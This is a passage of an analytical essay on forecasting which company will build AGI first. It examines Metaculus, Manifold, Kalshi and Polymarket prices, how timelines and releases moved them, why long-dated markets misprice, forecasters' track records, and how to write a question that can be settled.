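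Newcomers alone could have produced most of Anthropic's rise. Six people joined between the spring copy, when Anthropic was at 20.5%, and 7 June, when it was at 26.4%. If nobody else forecast in that time, these six would have about 32% of the weight. If all six also put Anthropic above 26.4%, the median would rise to the value that had 74% of the older weight below it, ignoring the rescaling to 100%. That would explain the whole rise between those dates if about a quarter of the older weight was already above 26%. Six existing forecasters who raised their numbers could have had a similar effect, because an update counts as a new forecast.

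The newcomers probably did not see the race very differently from the earlier forecasters, though. If they had, the forecasts for Alphabet and OpenAI would likely have shifted too, but these moved by only 0.2 and 0.1 points after the spring copy. It seems more likely that old and new forecasters were reacting to the same news about Anthropic. Someone with access to individual forecasts could check this by comparing the same people's numbers at both dates.

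A Manifold market on which companies will announce AGI before 2027 is a weak cross-check. On 7 March 2026, with six traders, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind were at 12% each. On 9 May, with 11 traders, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were each at 14%. The prices therefore show no gain specific to Anthropic.

Old opinions also persist in Manifold's prices more than in Metaculus' medians. If somebody bought OpenAI/Microsoft shares in early 2025 and never returned, their purchase keeps the price higher until another trader bets against it. On Metaculus, their forecast would lose influence each time somebody else forecasts.

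### How the arrival date affects the winner

Suppose that today's leading laboratory has a 45% chance of being first if AGI arrives by the end of 2029, but only 20% if it arrives later, when competitors have had time to catch up. A richer rival has a 25% chance in an early race and 40% in a late one. Everyone else has 30% and 40%. These numbers are invented, and they stay fixed while the chance of an early arrival changes:

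| Chance that AGI arrives by end of 2029 | Today's leader | Richer rival | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27.5% | 35.5% | 37.0% |
| 42% | 30.5% | 33.7% | 35.8% |
| 60% | 35.0% | 31.0% | 34.0% |

At 30%, the leader's figure is 0.30 × 45% + 0.70 × 20%, or 27.5%. It rises by 7.5 points as the chance of an early arrival doubles, and the leader overtakes the rival when that chance passes 50%. Nobody in this example has learned anything new about either laboratory. In general, a laboratory's share changes by:

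change in the chance of an early arrival × (its chance in an early race − its chance in a late race)

The first two rows use realistic values for the arrival date. Metaculus question 5121 asks when AGI will arrive, and copies of it give these medians:

| Date of copy | Median date | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparently early 2025 | Mid-2030 | 2026 to 2039 | – |
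| 26 Feb 2026 | April 2033 | – | about 1,800 |
| 15 March 2026 | Sept 2032 | – | about 1,800 |
| 20 March 2026 | Aug 2032 | – | about 1,800 |
| 7 June 2026 | Dec 2032 | – | about 1,900 |
| 20 June 2026 | Feb 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | about 1,900 |
| 26 Oct 2026 | 8 Nov 2030 | March 2028 to Oct 2036 | about 1,900 |

The early 2025 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's summary of an essay. The February and March figures come from copies in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* and *Metaculus AGI Question*, and from a page of AGI questions on the same site. The rest are from Metaculus.

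Forecasters' expected date for AGI moved almost three years later between early 2025 and February 2026, then more than two years earlier between June and October 2026. The forecast for Metaculus' separate question on a "weakly general" AI system, which has easier criteria, also moved earlier over those four months, from June 2028 to September 2027.

Changed timelines can't explain much of Anthropic's rise between the spring copy and June. The median date moved slightly later, from August or September 2032 in mid-March to December 2032 on 7 June. If Anthropic had been the laboratory most likely to win an early race, this delay would have lowered its share a little.

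The forecast arrival date moved substantially earlier after 20 June. Linear interpolation between the quartile and the median puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 at about 30% on 20 June and about 42% on 26 October. In the invented example, that 12-point rise adds 3 points to the leader's share and takes 1.8 from the richer rival's. It could add 8.7 points to a laboratory's share only if the laboratory's chance of winning were about 72 points higher in an early race than in a late one, say 80% against 8%. So the timeline change since June has probably altered the odds on question 39058 by a few points at most.

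The causes overlap. GPT-6 Astra could have persuaded a forecaster both that AGI was closer and that OpenAI was more likely to build it, and even individual forecasts couldn't fully separate those two effects. The effect of shorter timelines also depends on which laboratory people consider the early favorite. Alphabet might be strongest in both an early and a late race, in which case shorter timelines would hardly change its share.

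### Why the favorites differed in November 2025

Around 20 November 2025, 61 forecasters on Metaculus put Alphabet ahead of OpenAI by 35.2% to 21.5%. Four days later, 60 traders on Manifold put OpenAI/Microsoft ahead of Google by 29% to 24%. News between those dates is unlikely to explain the difference, because the main release that month had been Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Microsoft's share roughly accounts for OpenAI's lead over Google on Manifold, but Alphabet's lead of nearly 14 points on Metaculus still needs explaining.

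The most likely reason is that the first-to-reveal market still reflected old opinions. In April 2025, OpenAI/Microsoft led Google by 11 points in that market. Nine days later, OpenAI, listed without Microsoft, led by 15 points in *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?*, which had 43 traders. Manifold's users clearly favored OpenAI that spring, and few new traders joined the first-to-reveal market before November, so its November price may not yet have fully reflected Google's progress. Metaculus opened question 39058 in August 2025, so none of its forecasts were made in the spring.

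Different deadlines could also lead forecasters with the same beliefs to pick different favorites. Manifold's fallback clause makes its market largely a forecast of who will be ahead at the end of 2029, while Metaculus question 39058 runs until 2075. In the invented example, if each laboratory is as likely to have made the most progress by the end of 2029 as it is to win an early race, a Manifold trader should price the leader at 45% and the rival at 25%. With a 30% chance of an early arrival, the same trader should give them 27.5% and 35.5% on Metaculus.

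The deadline explanation would fit OpenAI and Alphabet only if traders thought OpenAI was ahead in the short term, but Google's models had led the Chatbot Arena leaderboard at the end of every month from August. Traders could reasonably have judged the laboratories on something else, but the explanation is still weaker than it first appears.

The Information claims that two separate Manifold markets had Google DeepMind as the favorite, but doesn't name the markets. The article has no visible date, but it mentions a recent remark by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI "next year", which together suggest about December 2025.

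The report and the copy of 24 November can both be right. Google needed to gain only 2.5 points from OpenAI/Microsoft to draw level, and one or two bets could have done that in early December. The mood favored Google. The Deep View's *Prediction markets*, from the same month, had a headline saying that Google would win the 2026 AI race, and commented on traders' pessimism about OpenAI. Alternatively, The Information may have meant different markets, perhaps ones that listed OpenAI without Microsoft. "Manifold's favorite" is therefore ambiguous without the name of a market and a date.

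### Matching the moves to releases

The table sets the available changes beside some of the releases and other events in the same periods.

| Period | Change | Events |
|---|---|---|
| April to Nov 2025, Manifold | Meta +4.8, Google +4, Anthropic −4 | Mark Zuckerberg's claim about superintelligence (July); GPT-5 and an upgrade to Claude Opus 4 (August); Gemini 3 Pro (November) |
| Nov 2025 to 7 June 2026, Metaculus | Anthropic +8.7, Alphabet −2.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 Feb); Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb); GPT-5.4 (5 March); leak about Claude Mythos (26 March); Claude Opus 4.7 (16 April) |
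| After 7 June 2026, Metaculus | Not available | Claude Fable 5 (9 June), its suspension (12 June) and return (1 July); departures from Google (August); GPT-6 Astra (3 Sept) |

Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, said in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight", according to the Guardian article *‘It’s missing something’* (2025). That might have encouraged a trader to buy Meta at around 1%. But a price that low takes little mana to move, and the trader could just as well have bought it because they thought 1% was too low.

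The release of Gemini 3 Pro is the closest thing to a natural test of whether a new model changes the forecasts. If the earliest copy of question 39058 is from 14 November, Google released the model between that copy and the next one, from 20 November. Alphabet's probability rose from 34.6% to 35.2%, so either the release hardly impressed forecasters or few of them had returned to the question by then. The second explanation is at least as likely, because both copies list 61 forecasters.

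Anthropic's rise has too many possible causes to single one out. DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* (2026), a page that tracks prediction markets, dates the five events of that period, three of which concern Anthropic. Opus 4.6 took first place on Arena within a day of its release in February. Yet Anthropic gained only 2.8 points by the spring copy and 5.9 afterwards, which suggests that later events mattered more or that forecasters were slow to react. The spring copy has no exact date, so Opus 4.7 could have come out before or after it.

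Although the copies are far apart, they show that no event before June 2026 had a large effect on Alphabet's or OpenAI's probability that lasted until the next copy. They could still have missed brief jumps. For example, Alphabet could have reached 45% in December and fallen back by spring without the change appearing in these figures.

The events since June may well have been larger than earlier ones. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7 milhões* (2026) reported that on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered foreigners' access to it suspended, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew it. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several top researchers were leaving to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate machine-learning research. Under Manifold's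 rules, a win for Discovery Loop would count as "another specific company", so the departures could shift some probability away from Google as well as between the named laboratories.

Markets on which company has the best model react much faster. They settle on Arena's ranking on a fixed day, so one release can decide the outcome. In August 2025, OpenAI reached 73% in Polymarket's monthly contract before Google retook the lead and won. A copy of Polymarket's *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* (2025) from 12 January 2026 had Google at 79% and Anthropic at 3.6%, but Anthropic won. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) reports that this was part of a run of monthly wins for Anthropic from February to September, which ended when Google won in October.

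The favorite in Kalshi's contract on the best AI at the end of 2026 also changed. Google's Gemini led with 51% in late January, according to Solflare, and Anthropic's Claude led with 66.2% on 14 August, according to Lance!. Forecasters on question 39058 were right to react less, because a laboratory can lose the top place on Arena several times and still build AGI first. If they had followed the leaderboard, Alphabet would have lost its lead in their forecasts to Anthropic in February 2026 and regained it in October.

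## Judging how far to trust the numbers

No question about who will build AGI first has resolved yet, so forecasters' accuracy on these questions can't be scored. Readers can only judge the forecasts indirectly, by checking whether anyone gains by correcting a wrong number, whether related market prices contradict each other, how forecasts on similar questions turned out, and who is forecasting. People have little to gain by correcting a wrong forecast, and the results of the other three checks are mixed.

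### Rewards for correcting a wrong number

Suppose a real-money market asks which company will build AGI first and closes in five years. One of the companies has no chance, but its Yes shares trade at 10 cents. A trader who knows this can buy a No share for 90 cents and collect a dollar when the market closes. In a savings account that pays 4% a year, the same 90 cents would grow to $1.09, so even a trader who is certain of being right would earn more from savings than from correcting the price.

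In general, betting against an answer beats saving only if:

(1 − price) × (1 + interest rate)^years < chance that the answer loses

Long-dated markets tend to overprice outsiders because traders can earn more from interest than from betting against them. At 4% interest, the price of a candidate with no chance can stay as high as 4 cents on the dollar with one year to go, 18 cents with five years and 32 cents with ten. A trader who bet against the candidate could take a profit early if the price fell, but that depends on other traders making the same bet, and they have the same reason not to.

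The effect is also large for more likely events. In April 2026, Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 stood at 44%, according to Solflare, with about 3.7 years left. At 4% interest, buying No made sense only for traders who put the chance of an announcement below 35%. Yes shares pay out as soon as OpenAI makes the announcement. If that would happen halfway through the period on average, buying Yes made sense only for traders who put the chance above about 47%. Traders with estimates between 35% and 47% had no financial reason to trade, even before fees.

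Platforms have tried to fix this. Kalshi has paid interest on money in open positions, and Polymarket has paid a similar reward on some long-running markets. If the rate matches what a trader could earn elsewhere, the gap between 35% and 47% almost disappears. Manifold has lent users back part of the mana they had staked so they could bet it on something else. The terms of these schemes change, so it is worth checking whether a particular contract qualifies.

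Metaculus ties up no money, but its rule for early resolution means forecasters gain almost nothing by updating their forecasts on question 39058. A forecaster might have entered the community's November 2025 percentages and, by June 2026, agreed with the new ones, which had Anthropic almost nine percentage points higher. If the forecast counted for the question's full fifty years, they would lose an expected 1.6 points by leaving the old numbers in place, on a scale where a perfect forecast earns 100. If AGI arrives in November 2030, they would lose about 0.14 points. Scoring people against later forecasts instead of the final answer would reward them sooner.

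The long wait is only part of the problem. By June 2026, people had traded $78,000 on Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI. The contract had only six months left, so the interest lost by tying up money could not have deterred many people. By comparison, The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026) reports that trading on when Anthropic would list its shares had reached $6 million by 28 October 2026. The Information reported nearly $10 million in bets on OpenAI's latest model in a single week in about December 2025. Traders evidently care about AI companies, but they seem to prefer questions with answers nobody can dispute, and few want to risk money on what counts as announcing AGI.

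Astral Codex Ten makes a similar complaint about political questions. Many important ones are about the distant future, depend on some other event or are hard to resolve, and sports betting is an easier way to make money. The blog adds that people can lose a bet on a technicality even when they were essentially right.

The quickest way to apply this check is to calculate a correct bet's annual return. If that is less than a savings account pays, nobody has a financial reason to correct the price. On Metaculus, the warning sign is a community prediction that hardly moves after important news while the number of forecasters stays the same, as probably happened when Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

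### Prices that contradict each other

An announcement before October is also an announcement before January, so a contract with the earlier deadline should never cost more than the same contract with the later deadline. If it does, a trader can profit from the price difference without knowing anything about AI.

For example, suppose traders will pay 30 cents for Yes on "before October" while Yes on "before January" costs 15 cents. A trader buys No on the October contract for 70 cents and Yes on the January contract for 15, which makes 85 cents in total:

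- If a company announces AGI before October, the January contract pays $1.
- If the announcement comes between October and January, both contracts pay, for a total of $2.
- If no announcement comes, the October contract pays $1.

The trader gains at least 15 cents, less fees. In a busy market, somebody would take this opportunity within minutes. If the contradiction lasts for days, either hardly any shares are on offer at those prices or nobody is watching, and either way the prices deserve little weight.

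Some apparent contradictions come from old trades. Octagon AI has these figures from the spring of 2026 for Kalshi's market on any company announcing AGI:

| Deadline | Cost of Yes | Cost of No | Range implied for Yes | Last trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 July 2026 | 16¢ | 89¢ | 11% to 16% | 17% |
| Before 1 October 2026 | 19¢ | 84¢ | 16% to 19% | 19% |

Buying No at 89 cents amounts to selling Yes at 11, which gives the lower end of the first range. The two contracts are in the right order, but the July contract's last trade, at 17%, was already out of date because anyone could buy it for 16 cents. A website that listed only last trades could show October far above January 2027 if the October contract had last traded on a day of excitement and a January contract on a quiet one. Checking the current offers would show whether the contradiction was real.

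The October contract should have resolved No, since no company is known to have made the explicit official statement that Kalshi's rules require. That outcome is weak evidence of whether 19% was a good price in the spring, because an event with a 19% chance usually doesn't happen.

In April 2026, the prices of Kalshi's separate contracts on OpenAI also rose with later deadlines, as they should, from 15% before 2027 to 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The differences give an 11% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI during 2027 and an 18% chance that it would during 2028 or 2029. If it had made no announcement by the start of 2027, its chance of making one that year would be 11 / 85, or 13%. If it still had not by the start of 2028, its chance over the next two years would be 18 / 74, or 24%, which is also about 13% a year. The prices were consistent, but they look like a constant yearly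 chance rather than a view about when OpenAI would reach AGI.

Prices can also be too similar to trust. In March 2026, a Manifold market with ten traders on which companies would announce AGI before 2027 had OpenAI at 12%, Anthropic and xAI at 11% each, and Google DeepMind at 10%. Each company's announcement is judged by its own definition of AGI, and these definitions have little in common. OpenAI's is about outperforming people at most economically valuable work, while the market description gives "a maximally truth-seeking AI" as an example of what xAI might mean. The companies also differ in how much they like to make grand announcements. Given these differences, their probabilities are unlikely to be so close.

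The four companies had also been level earlier that month, and three of them rose together by May. Traders seem to have chosen one figure for "some big AI company" and used it for each. The market's ranking of the four is therefore close to worthless, even though 12% is a reasonable figure for OpenAI.

The same prices are hard to reconcile with Kalshi's. If the four announcements were independent, Manifold's prices would imply a 37% chance of at least one before 2027. Kalshi's traders gave less than a 20% chance of an announcement by any company before October. The extra three months and Manifold's looser rules explain some of the gap. The four chances may also largely overlap, because one company's announcement could prompt the others, but with ten traders it is more likely that nobody had compared the two markets.

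Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 stood at 13% in June 2026, the latest available price, after moving between 10% and 33% over three months. Swings that wide can be a fair response to news, as long as contracts at 10 cents don't rise to 33 cents more than 30% of the time (10 / 33). If they did, traders could profit by buying every such contract at 10 cents and selling whenever one reached 33. It helps to look for the news behind a swing, because a price that triples on a day when nothing happened probably reflects one large order.

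For the same event and deadline, Kalshi's odds were 15% in April, and The Information reported 11% to 15% across the two sites in about December 2025. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups, because traders can see both sites and tend to bring their prices together.

### The record on similar questions

In the largest recent test of AI forecasting, 421 people predicted how AI would progress during 2025. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, reviewed the results together with the AI Digest, which ran the survey, and the AI Futures Project. The median forecasts for five benchmarks and two wider measures turned out as follows:

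| Subject | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
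| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI concludes that forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results elsewhere. That is fair, but the benchmark record is a little weaker than this suggests. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%, but a later correction to 72.6% doubled the error to almost 13 points. The FrontierMath forecast was also much easier for anyone who had heard about OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey.

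The revenue forecast was the least accurate. Some of the error arose because the survey used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 in its starting figure. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many people expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from that higher start, but it grew 4.8 times.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. Answering 50% to every question would have given a slightly smaller average squared error (0.250 against 0.258), though three questions are far too few to conclude much. Epoch AI connects the low weapons forecast with a study in which superforecasters (people with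 an exceptional forecasting record) and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI could help with biological work.

Little of this carries over to forecasts of who will build AGI first, because none of the questions was about which company would lead. They were all about how far the field would get, and the revenue question added three rivals together. A forecaster could have predicted every benchmark correctly without knowing whether Alphabet or Anthropic was ahead. The survey does suggest that people with an interest in AI can extrapolate a measured trend for a year. But who builds AGI first depends more on money, staff and company strategy, and forecasters did worst on the one question about money. If they also tend to underestimate the speed of progress, they should give more weight to whoever would win an early race.

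Monthly markets on the best AI model are closer in subject, since traders bet on which company will lead. 吳 (2026), in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, reports Polymarket's mid-October 2026 prices for the end of that month, with Google at 70%, Anthropic at 23%, Meta at 3.5% and OpenAI below 1%. Google won, but two earlier favorites on the same site lost. Google had been at 79% in January for the end of March, and OpenAI at 73% during August 2025.

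These three cases are not a fair sample, because people remember upsets. Still, they suggest that knowledge of who is leading goes out of date quickly. Traders betting real money were right 18 days ahead, but 11 weeks ahead they gave the eventual winner less than a 4% chance. By comparison, the median date for AGI on Metaculus is four years away. First place on a leaderboard probably changes hands more easily than a real lead in research, since a few points on one release can decide it. The January failure therefore somewhat overstates how hard it is to predict the research leader. Even so, I think it is the strongest available evidence against a confident forecast for any single laboratory.

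Good Judgment Open's question on the 2025 ARC Prize also asked which organization would come first, and it resolved to "Another organization". Forecasters had given that answer 28%, just behind OpenAI at 29%. Google had 17%, Anthropic and xAI 9% each, DeepSeek 6% and Meta 3%. Under Metaculus' scoring formula, 28% on the right answer out of seven earns 35 points, while giving every answer the same chance earns 0. So the crowd did better than an even split, but it narrowly favored the wrong answer.

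The low turnout makes this a good comparison. Only 23 people took part, making 60 forecasts in total, while the site's questions average 136 people and 367 forecasts in their first six months. But the difference in subject weakens the comparison. The contest ran on Kaggle, a site for open data-science competitions, where a small team can beat a famous laboratory, whereas building AGI will probably take far more computing power than a small team can afford. The result is a reason to take "Other" seriously on question 39058, but not to raise it to 28%.

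Metaculus' forecasters also did well on whether a major laboratory would claim AGI in 2025. They gave it a 1% chance, and none did. But that question was easy, so getting it right is weak evidence of skill at choosing between three strong laboratories. The warning sign for this check is a track record made up mostly of easy questions, or of questions that resolve within weeks.

### Who is forecasting

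Forecasters on these sites are self-selected. Epoch AI's survey gives some idea of who takes part when the subject is AI. The organizers recruited mainly through X and a monthly newsletter. Of the 421 respondents, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, most of them for five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

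An unusual crowd can still be accurate. In the same survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. But people who follow the same newsletters and accounts are likely to make the same mistakes, and adding more of them won't cancel those mistakes out. The 98 forecasters on question 39058 may therefore provide much less information than 98 independent forecasters would.

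Some participants are also fans of a particular company. Using the median limits their effect. If ten of 98 equally weighted forecasters put 90% on OpenAI out of enthusiasm, they would raise a simple average by about seven points but move the median only to the 56th percentile of the other forecasts. Fans who update often have more influence, because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. In a Manifold market with only 60 traders, one fan's purchase can distort the price for a long time. If a company's odds are much higher on one site than on another on the same date and under similar rules, fans may account for part of the difference.

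The Information reports that AI companies are trying to stop their employees from using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. Insider trading is unfair to other traders, but it can make a price more accurate. For example, an OpenAI employee who knows the company is drafting an announcement can push Polymarket's price in the right direction weeks before the news.

This works much less well for first-builder questions. An OpenAI employee may know what OpenAI's next model can do but not what Google's or Anthropic's can, and being first depends on all of them. Seeing an impressive unreleased model could easily make someone too confident in their own employer if rivals have equally impressive unreleased models. If one laboratory's staff made more forecasts than the others', its percentage would rise even if it were no more likely to be first.

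Announcement markets are also weak because insiders may be able to decide the outcome as well as know it. An executive who held Yes shares would have a reason to say "we have achieved AGI" in the exact words the rules require. Polymarket's contract has had $78,000 in trades, so the possible winnings are trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, though not for an employee.

The usual sign of inside information is a sharp price move without public news. On 28 March 2026, Octagon AI recorded a rise from 5% to 14% in Kalshi's any-company market and had no research to explain it. An insider could have caused the rise, but so could a single impatient buyer in a thin market, or a late reaction to Jensen Huang's remark that month that "we've achieved AGI". If the price falls back within days, an impatient buyer is the more likely explanation.

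More of the forecasters are also AI systems. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that two AI models took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, in early September 2026. The co-founder of one start-up used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and his partner expects AI systems to dominate such markets soon. Both sell forecasting tools, so they have an interest in saying this.

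Metaculus leaves bots out of the community prediction by default, but it can't stop people from asking a chatbot and entering the answer. If many forecasters consult the same few models, their forecasts will be less independent than they look. Those models also come from the companies the first-builder questions are about. Asking several models who will build AGI first, and comparing their answers about their own makers, would be an easy way to look for bias.

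### The case for using the numbers

The usual alternative to these forecasts is a prominent person's opinion. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Brockman suggesting, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, that AGI dates from "about this time". He gave no probability and no definition, so nobody will ever be able to show that he was wrong. He is also president of the company that sells the model. Business Today reports that Gary Marcus objected to a similar claim by Huang because it came with "no evidence and no definitions".

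By contrast, Metaculus's forecast of 33.1% for Alphabet on 7 June 2026 is specific enough to test. The date shows which events the forecasters could have known about. Anyone who disagrees can enter a different forecast, and because few people have taken part, a few new forecasts can easily distort the number or correct it.

There is also a mathematical reason to prefer a group's average forecast to one member's. Suppose three pundits put Alphabet's chance at 20%, 30% and 50%, which averages 33.3%. If Alphabet wins, the pundits' squared errors average 0.46, while the squared error of the average forecast is 0.44. If Alphabet loses, the figures are 0.13 and 0.11. Whatever the forecasts or the outcome, the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average of the pundits' squared errors. Metaculus uses a weighted median, which lacks this guarantee but is usually close to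 the average when opinions aren't badly lopsided.

The argument shows that the group beats a member picked at random, but not that it beats the best member. If the members share a bias, the group's average will have it too. Some people are also better forecasters than others. In Epoch AI's survey, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who both had established reputations in AI forecasting, came 3rd and 14th out of 421. A forecast from someone with that kind of record probably deserves at least as much weight as the community prediction on question 39058.

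## Writing a question that can be settled

Any logged-in user can propose a question on Metaculus, and moderators choose which ones to publish. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, and wants readers to be able to agree, before and after the event, on whether an outcome satisfies them. If nobody can establish what happened, Metaculus resolves the question as "Ambiguous". If the facts are clear but one of the question's assumptions turned out to be false, it annuls the question. Forecasters get no score in either case. A question about who will build AGI first could resolve as "Ambiguous" if researchers never agree that a system was AGI, or be annulled if the body that was supposed to judge it no longer exists.

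### Replacing the word AGI

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities at least matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Nobody could score that prediction as written. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt turned it into three abilities:

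- Automating AI research almost completely, so that AI advances without human help at least as fast as it would with human researchers.
- Automating almost all the scientific research that a single company or laboratory could do remotely, in most relevant fields.
- Automating the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt would count the prediction as clearly false if AI systems obviously could not do any of this by the start of July 2027. Writing in late 2025, he put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. His test is based on what the systems could do, so a shortage of computing power or a law against using them would not count against the prediction. The test can identify a clear failure, but it does not settle how to judge partial success. If AI could automate AI research but not most office jobs, people could still argue about whether Anthropic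 had been right.

A **measured capability**, such as automating 90% of AI research, is close to what many people worry about, but the laboratories competing to build AGI would have to measure it themselves. Greenblatt expects AI company employees to find full automation of AI research relatively easy to judge, but outsiders might have to wait if a company kept its best system private.

Laboratories could also choose a flattering measure. Greenblatt notes that Anthropic employees reported working only 20% to 40% faster with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although AI was probably writing most of the company's committed code. He also estimates that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. A laboratory could describe the same situation as "most of the code", "ten times faster" or "70% faster", and the laboratory that used the most generous measure would pass a threshold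 first. An outside evaluator could apply one test to every laboratory, but only if they all granted access.

An **economic threshold** is easier to check. One answer in *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition &gt;95%)?* requires US economic growth above 6% a year for two consecutive quarters, "attributed primarily to AI". It stood at 34% in an undated copy with seven traders. Official statistics would show the growth rate, but someone would still have to decide whether AI was the main cause. The statistics also would not show which organization built AGI first, because several companies' products could contribute to the same growth.

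Profits or revenue can identify a single company, but they measure sales, not whether the company has built AGI. Greenblatt expected annualized AI company revenue of around $100 billion by May 2027, even though he thought powerful AI by then was very unlikely. A laboratory that built AGI and never sold it would earn nothing from it. The profit test in OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft was meant to avoid that problem by requiring only the *ability* to earn the money, but someone would still have to judge that ability.

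If a **panel's verdict** settles the question, the judges can use any evidence, including evidence that nobody anticipated when the question opened. They can also decide what a system could do if nobody has run the obvious test. But experts disagree about AGI and change their standards, as they did over GPT-6 Astra, so the question has to specify the judges, their standard and the number of votes needed in advance.

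The number of votes matters more than it might seem. Suppose seven judges are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another:

| Votes needed to accept | Accepts a system that qualifies | Accepts one that does not | At least one false acceptance in ten such votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 97% | 3.3% | 29% |
| 5 of 7 | 85% | 0.5% | 5% |

Requiring five votes seems the better rule, because the panel can reconsider a system it wrongly rejected, while money a market has paid out is hard to recover. Judges who read the same reports will often make the same mistakes, so real panels would do worse than these figures.

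It is probably best to combine a measured capability with a panel of judges. The measurement gives the judges something definite to decide, and the judges can assess evidence that companies produce about themselves.

### The panel OpenAI and Microsoft created

OpenAI and Microsoft had a panel of this kind for about six months. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by the company. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

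On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later, an amendment to their agreement separated OpenAI's payments from AGI, and OpenAI (2026) announced it without mentioning the panel. Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, took the new payment terms to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder also reported that it was. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported more explicitly, in *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no formal duty to say whether it has reached AGI.

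OpenAI had not declared AGI by then, so the panel never had a declaration to verify. A forecasting question that relied on the panel's verdict would have been left with no one to resolve it, and Metaculus would probably have had to annul it. A question's panel shouldn't depend on a contract that two companies can rewrite, and it should be able to meet without waiting for a company to declare AGI.

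After a question opens, clarifications should explain the existing rules, and a substantive change should require a new question. On one Manifold market about AI milestones, a trader asked after the market had opened what counted as announcing AGI. Manifold let an AI program write the answer, which required an official public statement from authorized representatives. That definition was sensible, but people who had already traded might have assumed a different one.

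### Dates, answers and deadlines

For a question that outsiders have to settle, the date when they can first test a system seems better than the date when the laboratory finished it, which they can rarely check. The question should also state a time zone, because Metaculus uses UTC unless the question specifies another. An announcement in San Francisco at 5 p.m. on 31 December would come an hour after a year-end deadline in UTC.

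**The list of organizations.** A long list gives readers more detail, but it can raise the total probability that forecasters give to outsiders. A reasonable compromise is to list every organization with perhaps a 3% chance or more, plus "a government" and "another organization". Adding a company halfway through would change what "another organization" means, so it is better to keep the original list and open a second question about "another organization" if that option becomes important.

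A question about who will build AGI first needs a rule for which organization gets credit. A rule based on ownership is easy to check but would credit investors. Crediting whoever did most of the research is fairer, but outsiders may not know who that was. A rule based on who decided when to start and stop training is narrower and gives the judges a specific fact to look for. It would credit a government that took control of a company's training run, but not one that only paid for it.

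If two companies qualify at nearly the same time, giving the win to the earlier one is simple, but the result may then depend on a few hours' difference in when they opened access. Splitting the payout is fairer, though some platforms may not support it. A separate "tie" answer works with any multiple-choice format and lets forecasters estimate how likely a near-tie is.

If no one has built AGI by the deadline, the question can resolve to whichever laboratory has made the most progress, but that mixes a forecast of who will build AGI first with a forecast of who will be ahead at the deadline. Annulling the question isolates the chance that each laboratory is first if AGI arrives in time, but forecasters get no score if it doesn't. If "nobody" is a possible answer, forecasters always get a score, and readers can still calculate the conditional chance from the published percentages.

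A question that relies on someone else's schedule should cover delays. For its question on the 2025 ARC Prize, Good Judgment Open planned to move the closing date if the organizers postponed the contest.

### Rewarding forecasters before AGI arrives

Forecasters may wait nine years to be rewarded on a question that closes in 2035. One solution is a series of short-term questions that resolve every year. Such questions can attract many forecasters. Metaculus' question about AGI claims in 2025 attracted nearly four times as many as question 39058 had in October 2026.

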